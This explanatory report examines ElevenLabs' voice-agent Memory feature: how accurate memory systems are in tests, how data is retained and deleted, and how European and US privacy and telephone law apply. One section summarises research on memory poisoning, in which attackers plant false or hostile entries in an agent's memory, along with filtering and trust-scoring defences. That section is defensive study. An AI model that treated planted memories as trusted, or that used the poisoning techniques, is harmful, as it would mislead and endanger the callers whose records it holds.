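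*EvalMem* (2026), a study of seven memory systems by researchers at Nankai University and elsewhere, found that retrieval faults were the most common. On LoCoMo, they affected 22.1% of all questions, compared with 7.7% for storage faults and 6.5% for faults in the final answer. This seems to conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who blamed extraction and updating. The results differ partly because Chen's team counted every fact a system should have stored, whereas the Nankai team counted only faults behind wrong answers, so a system could miss dozens of facts without penalty if no question asked about them.

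For a changed address, extraction, updating and retrieval all have to work. If they succeed 95%, 90% and 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the agent has the right address about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). These rates are illustrative and higher than most measured ones. Raising updating to 99% would increase the total to about 89%, while perfecting retrieval would increase it only to 85.5%, so a business should find its weakest step before paying for better search.

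### Memory of spoken conversations

Most memory tests use text, but *PERSIST* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests speech. Each of its 1,200 questions follows two earlier sessions in which several speakers revised their plans as they talked. The paper compares ordinary search by meaning with search that also uses who spoke and when, keeping the transcripts and the answering model the same.

For simple recall, the two methods were close, at 83% and 86%. When the question asked for the latest version of a fact, ordinary search led to a correct answer 42% of the time and the new method 82%. Ordinary search matches text by similarity, so it rates "I'm leaving on Friday" and "I'm leaving on Sunday" as nearly the same and cannot detect that the second replaced the first. Given the right records, the model answered 97% of questions correctly, so most of the remaining errors occurred before the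 model wrote its answer. The new method was trained on similar conversations, which may account for some of its lead.

Transcript quality also mattered. The system answered 85% of all questions correctly with a speech recogniser that got 5.3% of words wrong, and 72% with one that got 17.4% wrong. The weaker recogniser also mixed up the speakers much more often, which matters less on a call with one customer.

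The agent also has to recognise when a caller never mentioned something. The system from Lin and colleagues handled 96% of such questions correctly, but it was tested on only 54. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models that listen to audio directly a harder test, in which the history was filled with similar conversations that contained the wrong details. When the missing information concerned what someone had said, the models correctly declined to answer only 20% of the time on average. A caller's record could easily contain similarly misleading details, such as an old postcode when the caller has never given the new one.

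The best overall score in that test was 38.5%, with about ten minutes of users' speech in the history. Many of the questions were about voices, tone or background noise, which a phone company seldom needs to remember. The models also worked without a separate memory store, so the score doesn't predict how well a product like Memory would do.

### Misheard names, numbers and drugs

An average error rate doesn't show which words a recogniser gets wrong. Dropping "the" from an address does no harm, but changing "Mill Lane" to "Hill Lane" sends the post to another street. A number is only correct if every digit is, so a recogniser that gets each digit right 99% of the time will still make a mistake in about one in ten 11-digit phone numbers.

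A caller may notice a speech recognition error during the call and correct it. Once the error is in a memory record, it can affect every later call, and extraction may remove the context that would reveal it. For example, a patient tells a clinic's agent that she takes hydroxyzine for itching, and the recogniser writes "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug. A nurse who read the full sentence might wonder why the patient was taking it for an itch, but the memory record may contain only "takes hydralazine", which looks reasonable.

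A confidence score may not help. At Speechify, a language model produces the score from the transcript, and a clearly written "Hill Lane" contains no sign that it might have been misheard. The speech recogniser's own measure of uncertainty about the word would be more useful, if the platform provided it. For drugs, the agent could compare the name with the patient's prescriptions and refer any mismatch to a member of staff.

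### Checking a fact before acting on it

The easiest protection is revalidation, which means checking a stored fact again before relying on it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 stored addresses are wrong. If the agent confirms the address with every caller before sending a parcel, and callers catch nine in ten mistakes, five parcels go to the wrong address. These figures are illustrative, because none of the experiments above let the agent check a fact with the person it concerned.

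The wording of the question probably matters. A distracted caller can easily say yes to "Is it still 14 Hill Lane?", but "Where should we send it?" makes them give the address again, and the agent can compare it with the stored one. An open question also avoids revealing a private address to the wrong caller.

Asking helps with later calls only if the correction replaces the old fact, and current memory systems are bad at this. Goel and colleagues tested systems with simulated users who asked for facts to be changed or deleted. The best system carried out 47% of the deletions, and no system made more than 3.7% of the edits correctly. The edit test was strict because other facts that depended on the changed one also had to be correct. The researchers' connection to Mem0 also left out its command for deleting a specific record. Even so, an agent should read the record back from storage before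 it says "I've updated that for you."

### False memories planted on purpose

In memory poisoning, someone plants false or hostile content in an agent's memory to influence later conversations. Earlier research found that, under ideal conditions for the attacker, more than 95% of attempts to plant such content succeeded and 70% of attacks achieved their aim. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes more varied tests on agents that work with health records, along with two defences. One scores the agent's inputs and outputs for trustworthiness. The other filters suspicious memories and gives older memories less weight.

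Both defences depend on the trust threshold the developer sets. In the tests of memory filtering, a strict threshold could block every entry, including legitimate ones, while a loose one missed subtle attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) also found that filters that check memories before storage gave much less protection once attacks went beyond the simplest kind. Checking again at retrieval gives the system a second chance to catch bad entries, and Goel and colleagues found that checks at either stage improved resistance.

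According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), systems that store and retrieve memories readily perform better on long tasks but are easier to poison. A phone company's agent can be more selective about what it stores and retrieves than a personal assistant, because it needs to remember much less about each person.

If each caller has a separate record, a planted memory should affect only that caller's future conversations, unless the agent opens the wrong record. The person most likely to plant one is then a customer who claims that a supervisor promised a £50 refund. The agent should record this as something the caller said on a particular date, not as a promise the company made.

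### From chat histories to customer calls

The percentages from these tests are not error rates for phone agents, because the users are mostly simulated, the conversations are mostly typed, and the questions are difficult by design. Real calls also involve poor lines, strong accents and interruptions, but a company using a phone agent has a CRM to check against, and its customers talk about a fairly narrow range of subjects. The general finding that agents handle changed facts much worse than stable ones probably does apply to phone agents, since it appears in both text and speech.

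Short histories may also make the problem easier. If a customer speaks for half of each ten-minute call at 150 words a minute, ten calls contain about 7,500 of the customer's words, which a current model can read in one request. In the November tests by Goel and colleagues, a model given the whole history handled changed facts better than every memory system, but it fell behind on the longest histories. For someone who has called three times, an agent might do better with the old transcripts than with a condensed record, provided the extra reading doesn't delay its replies too much.

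As of 5 December 2026, ElevenLabs appears to have published no measurement of Memory's accuracy, and none of these experiments included it. A business that gets access could test it with pairs of calls. A tester would give an address in the first call, then change it, cancel the move or say nothing about it in the second. With 200 independent pairs and a 90% success rate, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a system that works 81% of the time from one that works 95% of the time, but 200 pairs are far too few to find a drug-name mix-up that happens once in 5,000 calls.

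## What ElevenLabs stores and for how long

ElevenAgents stores a transcript and a recording of every conversation for two years unless the business changes the settings. ElevenLabs has not published a retention period for memory records, so it is unclear how long an agent with Memory would keep a detail such as a caller's new address.

### From two years to zero days

According to ElevenLabs' *Retention*, a business can replace the two-year default with any number of days. Entering -1 keeps conversations indefinitely, and 0 schedules them for deletion. If every business kept the default and volume stayed at 15 million conversations a week, ElevenLabs would hold about 1.6 billion conversations at any time. The number must be lower, because weekly volume was a third of that in February and some enterprise customers have turned storage off.

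A business most likely sets one retention period for an ElevenLabs agent and chooses whether it applies to transcripts, recordings or both. The code samples in a fuller copy of ElevenLabs' *Retention* set a single number of days for the agent. *Get conversation details*, a reference page for developers, lists one deletion time per conversation, with separate switches for deleting the transcript and the audio. ElevenLabs also describes the settings as applying separately to transcripts and recordings, which could mean that each has its own period. At Phonic, another voice platform, a business can keep transcripts for 30 days and delete audio after four hours. An ElevenLabs customer who wants something similar may have to turn off recording.

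When a business shortens the retention period, it has to choose whether the change also applies to old conversations. Suppose a shop switches from two years to 30 days on 1 December 2026. If the change applies only to new conversations, a call from 30 November 2026 stays until November 2028. If it also applies to old ones, almost two years of history may be deleted at once, including calls that staff need for an open complaint.

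### Immediate and scheduled deletion

In an early 2025 version of *Retention*, ElevenLabs described a setting of 0 days as "immediate deletion". It now calls this "scheduled deletion" there, but still promises immediate deletion at 0 days in *Privacy*, an overview page.

"Scheduled" is probably the more accurate word. Developers can retrieve the time when a conversation is due for deletion, and the separate times when the platform deleted its logs, audio and transcript. This suggests that a background job deletes them and that it can do so at different times. The platform also needs the transcript for a while after the caller hangs up, to analyse the call and send the webhook. A setting of 0 therefore seems to mean "as soon as the job runs", and ElevenLabs doesn't appear to give a maximum delay. A business can measure the delay by making a few test calls and comparing when each call ended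 with when its data was deleted.

Deleting a transcript may also leave an entry for the conversation. ElevenLabs says the message count can be blank for an older conversation "whose transcript was deleted", so the entry must still be on file. An entry can include a user ID, the caller's phone number and the length of the call. One deletion switch covers the transcript "and PII" (personally identifiable information), which suggests that it deletes the phone number too. The switch's name is weak evidence, though, so a business should check an old entry.

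### Recording and redaction

Recording is on by default. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio saving*, turning it off stops new recordings, but the platform still makes transcripts and keeps old recordings until the retention period ends.

Enterprise customers can also redact what they keep. ElevenLabs' *Conversation history redaction* describes software that scans the transcript and audio after a call, replaces chosen details with labels in the transcript and bleeps them out of the recording. The business picks these details from a long list that includes names, card numbers, medical conditions and political opinions. In slower text channels such as email and WhatsApp, ElevenLabs redacts each message before storing it.

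ElevenLabs warns that the software doesn't detect everything. If it caught 99% of card numbers and 10,000 callers each read one out, 100 numbers would remain in the transcripts. The company advises businesses to select only the types of detail they need redacted, because detection improves with a shorter list. ElevenLabs administrators may also have access to internal logs that contain the unredacted text. If detection fails completely, the platform stores nothing.

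Audio can still leave the platform when recording is off. In November, ElevenLabs changed its webhooks and storage exports so that a business with redaction on and recording off receives redacted audio. The recording switch controls what ElevenLabs keeps, so the business may still have a copy on its own server.

Redaction could also undo much of the benefit of Memory. If addresses and dates are redacted, "I'm moving to 14 Mill Lane on 28 March" becomes "I'm moving to [LOCATION_ADDRESS] on [DATE]". ElevenLabs can also redact languages, so a note that a caller prefers Spanish could lose the word "Spanish". If Memory works from the redacted transcript, it will have little left to store, but if it works from the original, the memory record may keep details that the business asked the platform to remove. Murphy doesn't mention redaction.

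### Zero Retention Mode

For businesses that don't want ElevenLabs to keep anything, the company offers Zero Retention Mode, an enterprise setting intended mainly for healthcare and banking. According to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (per-agent)*, an agent in this mode leaves no recordings on ElevenLabs' systems, and no transcripts or call details that identify the caller. The business gets call information from the post-call webhook instead. If its server misses the webhook, ElevenLabs has no stored transcript to send later.

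Zero Retention Mode covers only API traffic, not the web interface, according to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*. An employee who tests an agent in the dashboard with a real customer's details could therefore leave a stored copy. ElevenLabs can also restrict the mode for customers whose use it considers high-risk. Agents in the mode can use only certain language models and can't connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol.

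Other companies that handle the call have their own data retention rules. *How we handle Zero Data Retention (ZDR) in LiveKit* (Blumenfeld, 2026) describes developers who have to check each model provider behind a voice agent because a customer's security team wants to know whether every provider deletes the data. A business that connects its own language model to ElevenAgents, or sends transcripts to an outside memory service, has to check those providers too.

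ElevenLabs recommends a retention period of at least six years to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But ElevenLabs' *HIPAA* requires Zero Retention Mode for any agent that handles protected health information. An American clinic can follow both only if it receives the transcripts through the webhook and keeps them in its own systems.

### Training on conversations

ElevenLabs uses some of its customers' data to improve its audio models. By default, it doesn't train on data from Enterprise customers, except where necessary to provide their service. Customers on other plans, free or paid, have to opt out in their account settings.

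The opt-out isn't retroactive. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause from ElevenLabs' privacy policy as of May 2026 that limits the opt-out to personal data provided afterwards. If a small shop runs an agent for six months before opting out, the opt-out covers only its later calls. The setting belongs to the shop's account, so callers can't use it themselves.

ElevenLabs' contracts prohibit outside language model providers from training on its customers' content, whether or not Zero Retention Mode is on. A business that connects a model through its own provider account should also check that provider's terms.

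The fine-tuning that Staniszewski announced at the summit may soon let businesses train models on their own conversations, with help from ElevenLabs' researchers. If a caller later had a transcript deleted, the model trained on it would still exist. Under its policy for fine-tuned music models, ElevenLabs keeps the training data for 30 days and also keeps the trained model. It doesn't appear to have published a policy for models fine-tuned on calls.

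### A 30-day transcript and a 90-day memory

Suppose the phone company sets a 30-day retention period. On 10 March, the customer who is moving house says he can only talk after 5 pm this week because he is packing. The agent condenses this to "Can only talk after 5 pm".

| Date | Transcript of the March call | Note in the memory record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Stored | Created after the call |
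| 9 April (day 30) | Due for deletion | Unknown |
| 9 May (day 60) | Expired from backups, if deleted on time | Unknown |
| 8 June (day 90) | No copy at ElevenLabs, except perhaps in logs | Recalled, if it still exists |

On 8 June, he asks for an engineer visit, and the agent offers him only evenings. He says he never asked for evenings. Nobody can find the words "this week" in the transcript because it no longer exists, and the mistaken note is the only record of what he said.

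ElevenLabs could delete each note along with the transcript it came from, give notes their own expiry date, as Speechify does, or keep them until someone deletes them. Murphy's description makes the first option unlikely. He promises an understanding of each customer that "compounds with every conversation", which would be hard to achieve if a 30-day setting for transcripts also erased the notes. Even the advertised example could fail, because if a customer mentioned his move on 1 March and next called on 20 April, 50 days later, the note would already be gone.

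ConductAtlas' *Data Retention* quotes a clause from ElevenLabs' general policy that allows the company to keep personal information for as long as its purposes require, or longer if the law requires or permits it. The clause sets no fixed period. ConductAtlas also recorded that in May, ElevenLabs removed a list of factors for deciding how long to keep information, including the data's sensitivity and the risk of harm.

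A fact can also outlive its transcript if the agent repeats it. If the agent mentions 14 Mill Lane when the customer calls on 9 April, the address enters the April transcript, which lasts until 9 May. The agent may then extract the address again and treat it as new. If the customer called every three weeks, an old fact could stay in memory for years without him repeating it. To prevent this, the system could count the expiry period from the date the caller last stated the fact and ignore the agent's mentions.

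Keeping the caller's original sentence with each note would have solved the problem of the evening visits, but the memory record would then contain parts of the transcript that the business had decided to delete. A good compromise would be to keep the sentence only for notes that could cause real trouble if wrong, such as a change of address.

### Following a deletion request

On 15 June, the annoyed customer asks the company to delete everything he has told its agent, as he has a legal right to do in many countries. Staff then have to deal with at least six kinds of copies of that information.

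| Copy | What ElevenLabs has documented | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The business can delete a conversation by its ID | Whether every summary and extracted detail goes too |
| Recording | The platform logs a separate deletion time for audio | Whether it disappears at the same moment as the transcript |
| Memory record | Nothing | Whether staff can delete it, and whether deleting a conversation removes the facts taken from it |
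| CRM | Agents can write to it, but the business runs it | Whether Memory or a Routine could write a deleted fact back |
| Webhook copies | The platform sends them to the business's server | How many other systems the business has passed them to |
| Backups | Deleted data stays for up to 30 days | Whether memory records will follow the same rule |

ElevenLabs' *Delete conversation* describes a command that removes one conversation at a time, so removing twelve calls from one customer takes twelve deletions. Staff can find the calls through the customer's user ID, but they will miss any call the business recorded under a different ID. ElevenLabs also warns that debugging and moderation logs may retain data after a "generation", its term for a piece of generated content, is deleted. It is unclear whether this warning applies to agents' conversations.

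If the customer makes his deletion request to the voice agent, that call produces another transcript and perhaps another note. Staff should therefore wait until the platform has finished processing the call before deleting anything. They also need to cancel any pending Routine that would call him, because it may hold his name and number.

If they finish on 16 June, the backup copies at ElevenLabs should expire by 16 July. The company shouldn't tell him that everything has been deleted before then, and even afterwards it couldn't be sure without documentation for Memory.

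### Memory under Zero Retention Mode

An agent in Zero Retention Mode probably can't use Memory if ElevenLabs stores the memory records on its own systems, unless ElevenLabs makes an exception. Memory has to store something about the caller, which the mode is meant to prevent. For health information, ElevenLabs designed the mode to keep transcripts, recordings, tool results, analytics and logs out of storage. A memory record with the date of a patient's scan would break that rule.

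Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, states in *Zero data retention* that its version of the mode excludes agents and conversations because these services must store data to work. ElevenLabs could exclude Memory in the same way. It may also need to check features that process conversations indirectly. In November, it stopped Triage, a tool that tracks problems with agents, from grouping issues from workspaces in Zero Retention Mode, which Triage had apparently done before.

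A business could still store the memories on its own server, much as in SurrealDB's design. ElevenLabs would process them during the call and keep none afterwards. This would satisfy a bank that doesn't want ElevenLabs to hold its customers' data. It wouldn't satisfy a caller who doesn't want anyone to hold their data, because the bank would still have it.

Routines have a similar problem, because a Routine that calls a mortgage applicant again after twenty minutes has to store her name and number until then. Murphy's examples of Routines come from mortgage lending and healthcare, where businesses are especially likely to use Zero Retention Mode, so ElevenLabs will have to solve this.

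Connecting a tool might turn Memory off. ElevenLabs' *11.ai integrations* explains that adding certain integrations to 11.ai, an ElevenLabs product that connects to everyday apps, puts the whole agent into Zero Retention Mode. If ElevenAgents worked the same way, connecting one sensitive database for a Routine could stop a clinic's agent from remembering anyone.

### Short records and full recordings

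A recording of a ten-minute call captures the caller's voice and mood, and perhaps a child talking in the next room. Someone who stole it might be able to clone the voice. A note that the caller prefers Spanish reveals much less. If a phone company kept a few such notes and deleted the recording, it would know less about its customer than it does now, and the customer could check the whole record in under a minute.

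This is a good argument for Memory only if the notes replace the recordings. By default, ElevenLabs keeps recordings and transcripts for two years, and it would store the notes in addition to them.

A lasting profile can also reveal more than the separate calls. Suppose a man mentions in January that he is out at work until five, in March that he is moving to a one-bedroom flat, and in May that his wife's name should come off the account. Each remark reveals little alone, but together they suggest that his marriage has ended and that his home is empty on weekdays. A nosy employee could learn this from three notes in ten seconds, whereas with recordings they would have to find the right three calls and listen to perhaps half an hour of audio.

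That difference is getting smaller, because staff can already search transcripts by meaning and a language model can summarise three calls almost instantly. A company with two years of transcripts has the material for a profile even if it never turns on Memory. But someone still has to decide to look through the transcripts, whereas Memory would prepare a profile of every returning customer in advance and give it to the agent, even if the call is only about a late parcel.

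The length of the record therefore matters less than what it contains and what the business deletes in return. A record limited to language, calling hours and a pending move, with no recordings and a 30-day limit on transcripts, would be less intrusive than ElevenLabs' current defaults. Free-text notes kept after their transcripts are deleted are much harder to justify, because the caller can't predict what they contain and nobody can check them against what the caller said. Callers may disagree about what is acceptable. A business could test this by having the agent ask "Shall I remember that for next time?" and counting how many people say no.

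## Privacy and telephone law for agents that remember and call back

A caller's right to refuse Memory depends largely on where they live. European privacy law covers almost everything a business stores about a customer. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so narrower laws on voiceprints, wiretapping, automated calls and health records each cover part of a conversation. California's wiretapping law dates from 1967 and the federal law on automated calls from 1991, so applying them to Memory or Routines requires some inference.

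### Controller and processor in Europe

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it for them. If the customer who is moving house lives in Germany, his phone company is the controller, because it chose to have an agent remember what he says. ElevenLabs is mostly a processor. The two companies need a contract that requires ElevenLabs to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, help with customers' requests about it, and delete or return it when the service ends. The company that runs the language model is another processor, and ElevenLabs needs the phone company's authorisation to use it.

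These roles depend on what each company does, whatever the contract calls them. ElevenLabs trains its audio models on a small shop's calls unless the shop opts out. This training serves ElevenLabs' own purpose, so the company probably becomes a controller for that use. It would then need its own legal basis for the training, and the shop would need one for sharing the calls.

Memory could also make it less clear who is the controller and who is the processor. European regulators let a processor choose technical details, such as which software to use, but expect the controller to decide which data to keep, for how long and who can see it. If Memory gave businesses no say in these decisions, ElevenLabs would find it harder to argue that it was only following their instructions.

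### A legal basis for remembering a move

The phone company needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for each use of the customer's data. When he asks for service at 14 Mill Lane, the company can use the address because it couldn't carry out the contract otherwise. The contract doesn't justify remembering a passing remark he made in March, because the company can provide his phone line without it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that data use qualifies on this ground only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract.

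The company could instead rely on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against the customer's. It could probably justify a note about a house move, since people who mention a move to their phone company can expect it to take an interest, but probably not a note about the divorce that led to the move. The customer can also object, and the company then has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

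The third option is consent. A question such as "Shall I remember that for next time?" could be enough if the customer understands what he is agreeing to, can say no without losing service, and can withdraw consent as easily as he gave it. The company must also be able to prove that he consented. If it deletes transcripts after 30 days, it should save the date and wording of his consent with the note.

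The purpose for which a company collects personal data limits how it can use that data later. A sales agent's mention of faster broadband at a customer's new address is arguably still close to the original purpose, but selling the moving date to a furniture shop is not.

The GDPR also requires the company to delete data it no longer needs, but doesn't set a number of days. PolyAI is wrong to attribute a 90-day limit to it. The phone company could justify keeping a record of the planned move until it has transferred the service, and the customer's preferred language for as long as he remains a customer. It would also need a reason to keep recordings for two years, and the fact that this was the default setting isn't a good one. When the company collects the data, it has to tell the customer how long it will keep the data or how it will decide.

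### Seeing, correcting and erasing the record

If the customer asks what the company has stored about him, the company normally has one month to answer, with up to two more for complicated requests. He is entitled to a copy of the memory record, including facts the agent inferred, and to know who has received the data. To meet this duty, a European business needs staff who can retrieve memory records. It must also check who is asking, or a former partner could obtain the whole record by email. If the record mentions his mother's move, she also has rights over that information.

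He can have mistakes corrected without undue delay. If he disputes the note that he can only talk after 5 pm, he can also ask the company to stop using it while staff check it. Because the transcript is gone, they have nothing to check the note against, so they might as well delete it.

Even if nobody complains, the company has to take reasonable steps to keep the record accurate. Memory systems that leave old addresses in place, as most did in tests, could therefore cause legal trouble as well as misdirected post.

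The right to erasure has exceptions. The company must delete a note it no longer needs, or one that depended on consent the customer has withdrawn, but it can keep invoices that tax law requires and records it needs for a legal claim. After his request in June, the company should delete the note about evening calls but can keep the final bill for Station Road. It must also pass the request on to others who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

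If the agent reads the customer's new address to the wrong person, the phone company has a personal data breach. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless harm is unlikely, and must also tell the customer if the risk to him is high. The risk would clearly be high if a violent former partner learned the address. ElevenLabs, as processor, would have to tell the phone company about any breach it discovered.

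The GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, and its introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A European lender that let the mortgage Routine refuse applicants would need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, and would usually have to offer a human review. If a manager approved every refusal without reading it, that would not count as a meaningful review.

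### Health and other sensitive facts

The GDPR has a stricter rule for information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing it. A phone company that wants to record a customer's illness would usually need explicit consent, while a clinic can rely on a separate exception for providing care.

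The stricter rule can cover facts that nobody states outright. In 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It held that the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation, so the rule applied. By the same reasoning, a note that a woman's wife will answer the door to the engineer could count as sensitive, even if the agent saved it only to record who would be home.

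The limits of this reasoning are less clear. "Prefers slow speech" might indicate hearing loss, or the caller may just dislike fast talkers. "Prefers Spanish" is weak evidence of ethnic origin, since people of many origins speak it. A business could avoid most of the doubt by keeping only the practical preference and asking explicitly before it stores a medical reason. It shouldn't rely on a filter alone, because the one Goel and colleagues tested missed some forbidden facts.

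### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act, but Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that it delayed only a few of the transparency duties.

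According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the AI notice must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction, which on a phone call means the greeting. The Act makes an exception where the AI is obvious to a reasonably attentive person, but a company using ElevenLabs' most lifelike voices can hardly rely on that exception.

According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the duty falls on the AI system's provider, which must design the system so that users are informed. ElevenLabs is the obvious provider, but the Act's definition also includes a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. That could include a phone company that builds "Anna from customer service" on ElevenAgents. Because the phone company writes the greeting and can delete the notice, leaving the duty to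 ElevenLabs would be unwise.

Two related duties could apply to the same agent. Businesses have to tell people when they use emotion recognition, one of the four areas listed in Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, so the duty probably covers an agent that detects anger from a caller's tone but not one that reads "I'm furious" in the transcript. Providers also have to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. That duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August, according to the European Commission (2026).

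Telling callers that the agent is an AI doesn't inform them that it takes notes, but one greeting can cover both: "You're speaking to an automated assistant, which keeps short notes for your next call." The full privacy information can go on a web page or in a text message.

### When a voice becomes a voiceprint in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers voiceprints, along with fingerprints, iris scans and scans of the hand or face. A voiceprint is a set of measurements taken from a person's voice that can identify them. An ordinary recording is not itself a voiceprint, though someone can extract these measurements from it.

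A note that a caller is moving to Mill Lane is therefore not a biometric identifier, whether the caller said it aloud or typed it. An agent that looks up such notes by phone number and PIN can store a great deal about a caller without BIPA applying. But if it recognises the caller by comparing their voice with a stored sample, it needs a voiceprint, and BIPA probably applies even if the agent stores nothing else.

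Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Since 2024, an electronic signature has been enough, so an agent could text the caller a form to sign. The company also needs a public deletion policy and must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award when a company collects the same voiceprint repeatedly by the same method.

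Courts have found it hard to decide whether BIPA applies when software analyses a voice for reasons other than identifying the speaker. In 2022, a federal judge in Chicago allowed a BIPA case over McDonald's drive-through voice assistant to continue because the complaint plausibly alleged that the software created voiceprints by measuring customers' voices. In a 2024 case about Facebook photos, a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone. A voice agent that separates the caller from a television in the background may measure voices without trying to learn whose they are. If it discards the measurements after the call, the company has a reasonable defence, but no ruling appears to settle the question for voice agents.

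BIPA exempts some patient information, as well as financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, which probably include the mortgage lender. The phone company has no such exemption. The GDPR similarly limits its stricter rule to biometric data used to identify a person uniquely.

### Two California wiretapping cases

California prohibits eavesdropping on a phone call without the consent of everyone on it. Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), callers can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, but the law exempts parties to the conversation, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains. Verizon, for example, isn't eavesdropping when it listens to a call made to Verizon. The dispute is over whether the AI supplier counts as part of the business or as an outsider on the call.

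In *Ambriz v. Google*, Misael Ambriz called Verizon's customer service, where a Google virtual agent answers first. He alleged that after he was transferred to a human representative, Google's software kept recording and analysing the conversation to help the representative, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). The judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 because CIPA exempts telephone companies and their agents, but allowed the plaintiff to amend it.

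On 10 February 2025, the judge allowed the amended case to proceed. Google had argued that it was only a service provider. The judge decided it was enough that Google could use the calls for its own benefit, whether or not it did, and found evidence of that capability in Google's terms of service. Top Class Actions (2025) quotes the judge as saying it would be "illogical" for Google to reserve a right to do something it couldn't do.

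*Taylor v. ConverseNow* is closer to what ElevenAgents does, because the AI handled the order itself. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery and gave her name, address and card details, believing she was dealing only with Domino's. She alleged that her call went to the servers of ConverseNow, whose assistants answer phones for more than a thousand restaurants, and that these assistants introduce themselves by name as store employees.

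On 11 August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected two arguments from ConverseNow in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's, like a tape recorder that the restaurant had plugged in, but its own website and privacy policy described using calls to improve its products, which a tape recorder can't do. It also argued that callers have no privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", but Taylor's complaint was about her card details and address, which she could reasonably have expected to stay private.

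The judge relied partly on older California cases, under which repeating a conversation afterwards is not eavesdropping, but secretly listening to it as it happens may be, even at the request of one of the speakers. SurrealDB's webhook runs after the call, so it may be safer than Zep's live proxy under the rule on interception, although a separate rule on secret recording could still apply to the original call. No court appears to have considered either design.

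In both rulings, the judge assumed that the complaint was true and decided only whether it described a plausible violation, so neither ruling means that Google or ConverseNow broke the law. Neither case appears to have reached a final judgment by early December 2026.

Other courts have reached different results. In November 2025, a court also used the capability test in ruling against Invoca, which analyses customer calls (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). But in January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. The claim was brought under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider's ordinary business, and the judge found that AI analysis was part of the service the provider sold.

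The capability test may also be weakening within California. In *Thele v. Google*, a case about Gemini in Gmail and other products, a federal judge there held in July 2026 that plaintiffs have to show what an AI tool did with their data. According to Inside Class Actions, the judge found that a tool's capabilities alone don't establish the concrete harm that federal courts require. Plaintiffs could instead sue in state courts, which don't have to apply that requirement. Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* describes a bill that, if enacted, would let only the state's attorney general bring the claims it covers, but it is unclear whether those would include claims over phone calls.

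ElevenLabs's legal exposure could depend heavily on the customer's plan. It doesn't normally train on Enterprise customers' data, so it could argue that its contract removes the capability that worried the judge in *Ambriz*. A small shop that has never opted out of training is in a weaker position under either test. If 2,000 Californian callers each proved one violation, the minimum damages would be $10 million. A caller might also sue the business. Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Drops Domino's Suit Over Use of Phone Calls to Train AI* (2025) reports that the plaintiff in an earlier case sued both Domino's and ConverseNow, then dropped the suit in January 2025.

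Consent would prevent most of these disputes. Farley and Saladrigas warn that the usual notice, "this call may be recorded", may not cover live analysis by another company. A greeting that tells callers they are speaking with an AI assistant from ElevenLabs, which processes and saves the conversation, would be much harder to challenge.

### Consent for calls that a Routine starts

A Routine that phones someone in the United States must also comply with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that this includes AI-generated voices. The FCC reasoned that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and it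 made no exception for software that works as well as a live agent. A call from an ElevenLabs agent therefore needs the same consent as a recorded message, even if the agent can hold a natural conversation.

The ruling covers calls that the business makes. It doesn't apply when the customer calls his phone company in April, but the company needs his consent before a Routine calls him back the next day. Consent can be oral for an informational call. If the call contains advertising or telemarketing, the business needs written consent, which can be electronic, and has to offer a way to opt out during the call. In both cases, the agent has to identify the business at the start.

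In the mortgage example, the applicant has asked for a mortgage, so a callback to check her income looks informational. If the agent also offers home insurance, the call contains advertising. Even without that offer, a court might decide that a lender calls applicants to sell them loans. The lender could avoid this argument by getting her consent on the application form, with an unticked box next to a sentence saying that it may make sales calls to her number with an AI voice. She must be able to leave the box blank and still get the mortgage.

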